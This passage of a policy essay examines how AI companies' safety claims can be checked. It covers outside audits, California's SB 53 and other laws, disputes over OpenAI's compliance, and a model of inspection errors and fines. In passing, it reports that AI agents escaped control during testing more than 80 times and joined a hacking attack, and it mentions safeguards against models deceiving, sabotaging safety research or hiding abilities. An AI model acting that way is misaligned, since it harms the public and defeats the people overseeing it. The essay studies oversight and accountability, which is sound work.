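| Company report | The company | Potentially everything | The company |
| Invited reviewer | The company | Whatever it agrees to show | Depends on the agreement |
| Government institute | The government, often with the company's consent | Often the model and some safeguards | The institute, within agreed limits |
| Required auditor | Depends on the rule, but often the company | Whatever the rule specifies | Depends on the rule |

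Companies know the most about their own safeguards, but they also have the strongest reason to overstate how well those safeguards work. GovAI says Anthropic in effect grades its own homework, since it sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to remove from its Risk Reports. But Anthropic shares the complete reports with employees who have regular clearance, and staff can report possible violations anonymously. A false report would therefore be riskier for the company than if only a few executives had seen it.

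Anthropic's 2026 policy also provides for outside review. At launch, it required this only when a report covered a "highly capable" model and Anthropic considered the public version of the report significantly redacted. A model counts as highly capable if it can replace large, leading research groups, or greatly speed them up, in fields where rapid advances might endanger international security. In February, Anthropic said its current models didn't yet require such a review, though it was running trials.

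When a review is required, the reviewers must know AI safety research well, have no major conflicts of interest, and have reasons to be honest about Anthropic. They see all or nearly all of the report and publish their assessment, including whether the redactions change its conclusions. These are good terms, but it is odd to tie the requirement to significant redactions, because a complete report can still be wrong and Anthropic itself decides whether its redactions are significant. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request reviews in April, which partly corrects this.

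Every year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures in its policy. This check could reveal a missing report, but a company can follow every procedure and still have a weak filter.

Anthropic argued that broader outside review wasn't feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. GovAI replied that Anthropic could help create such organisations by promising to work with them, since potential reviewers would then know there was demand.

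Government institutes don't depend on a company's fees and can more easily handle secret information. Britain's AISI, whose tests provided the best early outside evidence of Mythos's abilities, also studies safeguards, but it relies on companies for access. Governments also have their own interests. The American government was evaluating companies' models while fighting Anthropic in court, so a harsh verdict from it might have been hard to interpret.

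The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, would add outside auditors. Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire these auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

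The auditors are therefore supposed to be in place a month before the standards. If the standards turn out to be vague, the auditors may have little to check except whether each company follows its own rules. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, calls the president's framework self-regulatory, and a company that misses a voluntary deadline does not break the law. The Accord could still raise p considerably if the auditors can inspect safeguards without warning and publish what they find.

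### What the laws punish

A law can make a false declaration more expensive than a true one by fining companies that mislead people or break their own published rules.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, provides for both checking safeguards and punishing false statements. The law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes it as the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which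 outside evaluators took part.

Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they are following their frameworks. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It doesn't require an independent audit. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is.

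New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply, and those that don't sign must comply another way. Signatories write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that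 break the Act, including by giving the Commission misleading information.

Securities law protects people who buy shares. Rule 10b-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids companies from knowingly or recklessly deceiving investors about facts that matter to them, including in sales of private company shares. When a company lists on the stock market, the Securities Act of 1933 also lets investors sue it over a materially false statement in its registration document without proving that it meant to deceive them.

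American courts often hold that no reasonable investor would rely on vague optimism. A company therefore takes much less legal risk by writing "we take safety seriously" than by writing "our filters check every request", which could be shown to be false. This gives investors a reason to pay more attention to the second statement. But securities law only compensates investors for their losses and does nothing for members of the public who were put in danger. If investors care only about how powerful a model is, news that its safeguards were fake might not affect the share price, which would leave investors little to sue over.

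| Law | Who enforces it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US securities law | SEC and investors | Civil penalties and damages based on investors' losses |

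### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in effect for about a month when a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI chose that classification as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

The Midas Project argued that this classification triggered another duty (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against a High model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. SB 53 requires companies to follow their frameworks, so omitting the safeguards could have been illegal.

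OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cyber abilities with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but the company said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

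Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the newer model.

The Midas Project's point about timing is strong. If a company can explain what a rule means in the same document that reports its compliance, the rule constrains it very little. OpenAI also assumed that the model had High cyber abilities when it couldn't rule them out, but when it couldn't measure autonomy definitively, it relied on substitute tests and concluded that the model lacked it, so it didn't have to add more safeguards. None of this proves that OpenAI acted in bad faith, since badly drafted rules are common and it may have intended its reading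 all along.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. When Nolan returned to the dispute in July, after the Hugging Face attack, she reported no ruling or fine. The Midas Project pointed out that the models in the attack had clearly worked independently for long periods, so OpenAI could no longer use its February defence for those models. But the attack involved newer models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.3-Codex could do the same in February.

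The watchdog could bring its charge only because OpenAI had published a fairly specific framework and a report on the model. A company that had promised only "appropriate safeguards" would have been much harder to accuse. Fining companies for breaking their own rules therefore gives them a reason to write vaguer ones, unless the law also sets a minimum standard. The Midas Project's founder called SB 53's minimum standard low, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

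### California's case over the Hugging Face attack

The complaint in California's November lawsuit cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page, rather than SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI itself revealed the attack. In August, it asked California to extend the law, which it had originally opposed, to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents.

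California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored warning signs for weeks and broke its own internal policies. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet decided who is right.

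If the state wins, companies could face penalties for misleading safety statements even where no law on AI applies. That would make declarations riskier for an opportunistic company. The penalties would also cover statements about safeguards that customers never see.

The case also shows how hard it can be to get access. California was already formally investigating OpenAI when it served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Ordinary readers of OpenAI's declarations could hardly have found that out. But the state says OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about, and otherwise sent mostly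 public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. If a state with legal powers has to sue for such details, an invited reviewer is unlikely to get them from a company that wants to hide them.

### When inspectors make mistakes

Better enforcement also exposes honest companies to mistakes. With q as the chance of a false finding against a sincere company, the full separation condition is

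C_S − A + qF ≤ R ≤ C_H + pF.

In the running example, the sincere company's safeguards have a net cost of 2, the reward for being believed is 10, and pretending costs the opportunistic company 1. With a 30 per cent chance of exposure, the penalty must be at least 30 to deter pretending. If the inspector wrongly accuses 5 per cent of sincere companies, a penalty of 30 raises their expected net cost from 2 to 3.5. This is still well below the reward, so they continue to declare.

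Less accurate inspectors can do much more harm. The next table uses the smallest penalty that deters the opportunistic company in each case.

| Chance of exposing a pretence, p | Chance of a false finding, q | Smallest penalty, F | Sincere company's net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 5% | 30 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 20% | 30 | 8 |
| 10% | 5% | 90 | 6.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 90 | 11 |

In the last row the sincere company stops declaring because its costs exceed the reward of 10. The expected cost of false findings is 9q/p, so it depends on how often the inspector is wrong about sincere companies relative to how often it catches insincere ones. Legislators can raise F to make up for poor inspections, but sincere companies then pay a larger penalty when the inspector is wrong about them.

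Even if an inspector wrongly accuses only 5 per cent of sincere companies, its accusations can be unreliable when most companies are sincere. Suppose 80 of 100 companies are sincere and the other 20 are pretending. An inspector that catches 30 per cent of the pretenders will accuse six of them and four sincere companies, so 40 per cent of its accusations will be wrong. A clean report will raise the chance that a company is sincere only from 80 to 84 per cent, because most pretenders also pass. If the inspector caught 90 per cent of pretenders, a clean report would raise that chance to 97 per cent.

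Frequent inspections catch more pretenders but produce more false alarms. If the same inspector visits every month and each visit has an independent 5 per cent chance of error, a sincere company has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false finding in a year. With a penalty of 30, its expected penalty would be almost 14, so it would stop declaring.

A second, independent check before any penalty would largely solve this. Suppose the second inspector has the same error rates as the first, and the company pays only if both find against it in the same month. The chance of a wrongful penalty within the year falls to about 3 per cent, while the chance of catching a pretender is still about 68 per cent. A penalty of about 13 is then enough, and false findings cost the sincere company 0.4 on average.

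The calculation depends on the two inspectors making different mistakes. If both misread the same ambiguous rule, as people may have done with OpenAI's framework, the second check adds nothing. Clear standards therefore protect sincere companies as well as the public.

### Whether the fines are large enough

No one knows exactly how much an AI company gains from being believed, but some of the fines are small compared with any plausible estimate. For a company large enough to fall under SB 53's main duties, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

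For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fines look like this.

| Violation | Maximum fine | Average cost at a 30% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | $0.3 million |
| A repeat violation of the RAISE Act | $3 million | $0.9 million |
| A violation of the EU AI Act | $300 million | $90 million |

If a false declaration attracts enough customers to raise a company's revenue by 1 per cent, and half of that increase is profit, the company gains $50 million. The EU's maximum fine could deter it, but California would need to prove about 170 separate violations to offset the gain. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so these comparisons overstate how well the laws deter false declarations.

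The same arithmetic applies if a company breaks its framework to release a model sooner. If the safeguards it skipped would have delayed the launch by a month, and a month's sales would bring in $20 million of profit, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter the company even if it was certain to be caught.

Small fines can add up when a court counts many violations. In its case against OpenAI, California seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*. That would be a trivial amount if one misleading blog post counted as one violation. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. How much OpenAI might have to pay therefore depends heavily on what a court counts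 as one violation.

California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky. If courts can do this reliably, they take away part of the reward, so the law needs a smaller additional fine. But it is hard to separate the profits that came from a false statement about safety from those the company would have made anyway.

F includes more than fines, because a court's finding could also give customers a reason to leave and help investors who sue. For a company about to list on the stock market, these consequences may be a larger threat than the fines. If it sold $20 billion of shares and they lost a tenth of their value when investors learned that its safeguards were fake, investors would lose $2 billion. If the company had to compensate them fully and the chance of exposure was 30 per cent, a false statement would cost it $600 million on average. But investors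 would have to prove that the statement was materially false, and the company could argue that something else had caused part of the fall.

### Brundage's plan

Brundage, writing before the 2024 American election, wanted AI developers to be able to show that they aren't a significant danger to anyone else. Outsiders should have high confidence that a developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one or let thieves steal a dangerous model. They should also be confident that its statements about risks, safeguards and uses are complete and accurate, and that it doesn't plan to cause harm. If that changed, others should be able to see signs of it early enough to respond. He thought no pre-release model testing had come close to this standard.

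His plan has five parts:

- work out what information would reassure outsiders without giving away too much;
- track computing power, so that nobody can hide a large project;
- combine inspections, regulation and other existing methods with a worldwide system for rewarding whistleblowers;
- pay for research that makes all this easier;
- run prominent trials to show that it works.

The plan covers armies as well as companies, and Brundage takes several of his precedents from arms control. Rival countries have inspected each other's nuclear weapons facilities, and inspectors regularly visit chemical factories without exposing trade secrets. He models the trials on the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods for monitoring underground nuclear explosions. He suggests starting with companies, because trials between armies would need stronger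 foundations.

Whistleblowers may be the most useful check on a declared escalation, more useful than tracking computing power, because employees already know whether the company has switched off a filter or shown auditors a different model from the one it uses. Rewarding employees for reporting this could raise p without an inspector in every office. Brundage writes that such a programme would ideally pay few rewards, because companies would expect to be caught and wouldn't cheat.

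The size of the reward would matter. The SEC, whose programme Brundage cites, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Even 30 per cent of SB 53's maximum fine would be $300,000, which might not persuade an employee to report if they could lose $1 million in shares. By contrast, 10 per cent of a $300 million fine would be $30 million. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation when they report serious dangers, but it offers no such payment.

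Large rewards could also attract false reports. Brundage warns that a badly designed system could encourage people to cause the misconduct they report, spread disinformation or leak dangerous technology. The rewards would then raise q as well as p in the separation condition, so someone would have to check each report before punishing anyone.

### Secrecy, capture and cost

The most basic objection to all these checks is that a company may not be able to safely reveal the evidence outsiders need. Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could examine the evidence and confirm a claim without publishing the evidence itself. He also thinks regulation could help, since disclosing information doesn't put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors have to disclose the same information. Rivals could also exchange a little information at a time as they come to trust each other.

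An audit is useful only if the auditor is trustworthy. Readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic already had to rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic had removed much of the evidence. Auditors under the Accord would need at least the right METR had to disclose such removals.

Auditors may also favour the companies they check, especially if those companies choose and pay them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), using pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80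 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment is good evidence that who pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. Capture could be a worse problem in AI, because judging a company's safeguards leaves a friendly auditor more room for interpretation than measuring smoke from a chimney. The six companies in the Accord could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. But with so few companies and so few qualified people, auditors would still work with the same clients repeatedly, and many might hope to be hired by them one day.

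Audits also cost money and take experts' time. If an audit costs a sincere company 2 in the running example, its net cost rises from 3.5 to 5.5, still well below the reward of 10. A smaller company that would gain only 5 from being believed would stop declaring, even if its safeguards were excellent. Charging each company in proportion to its revenue would reduce that problem, but not the shortage of auditors. Until there are enough auditors, they could concentrate on the safeguards that outsiders can't see, such as the protection of model weights, and leave the public filters to researchers who can test them from outside.
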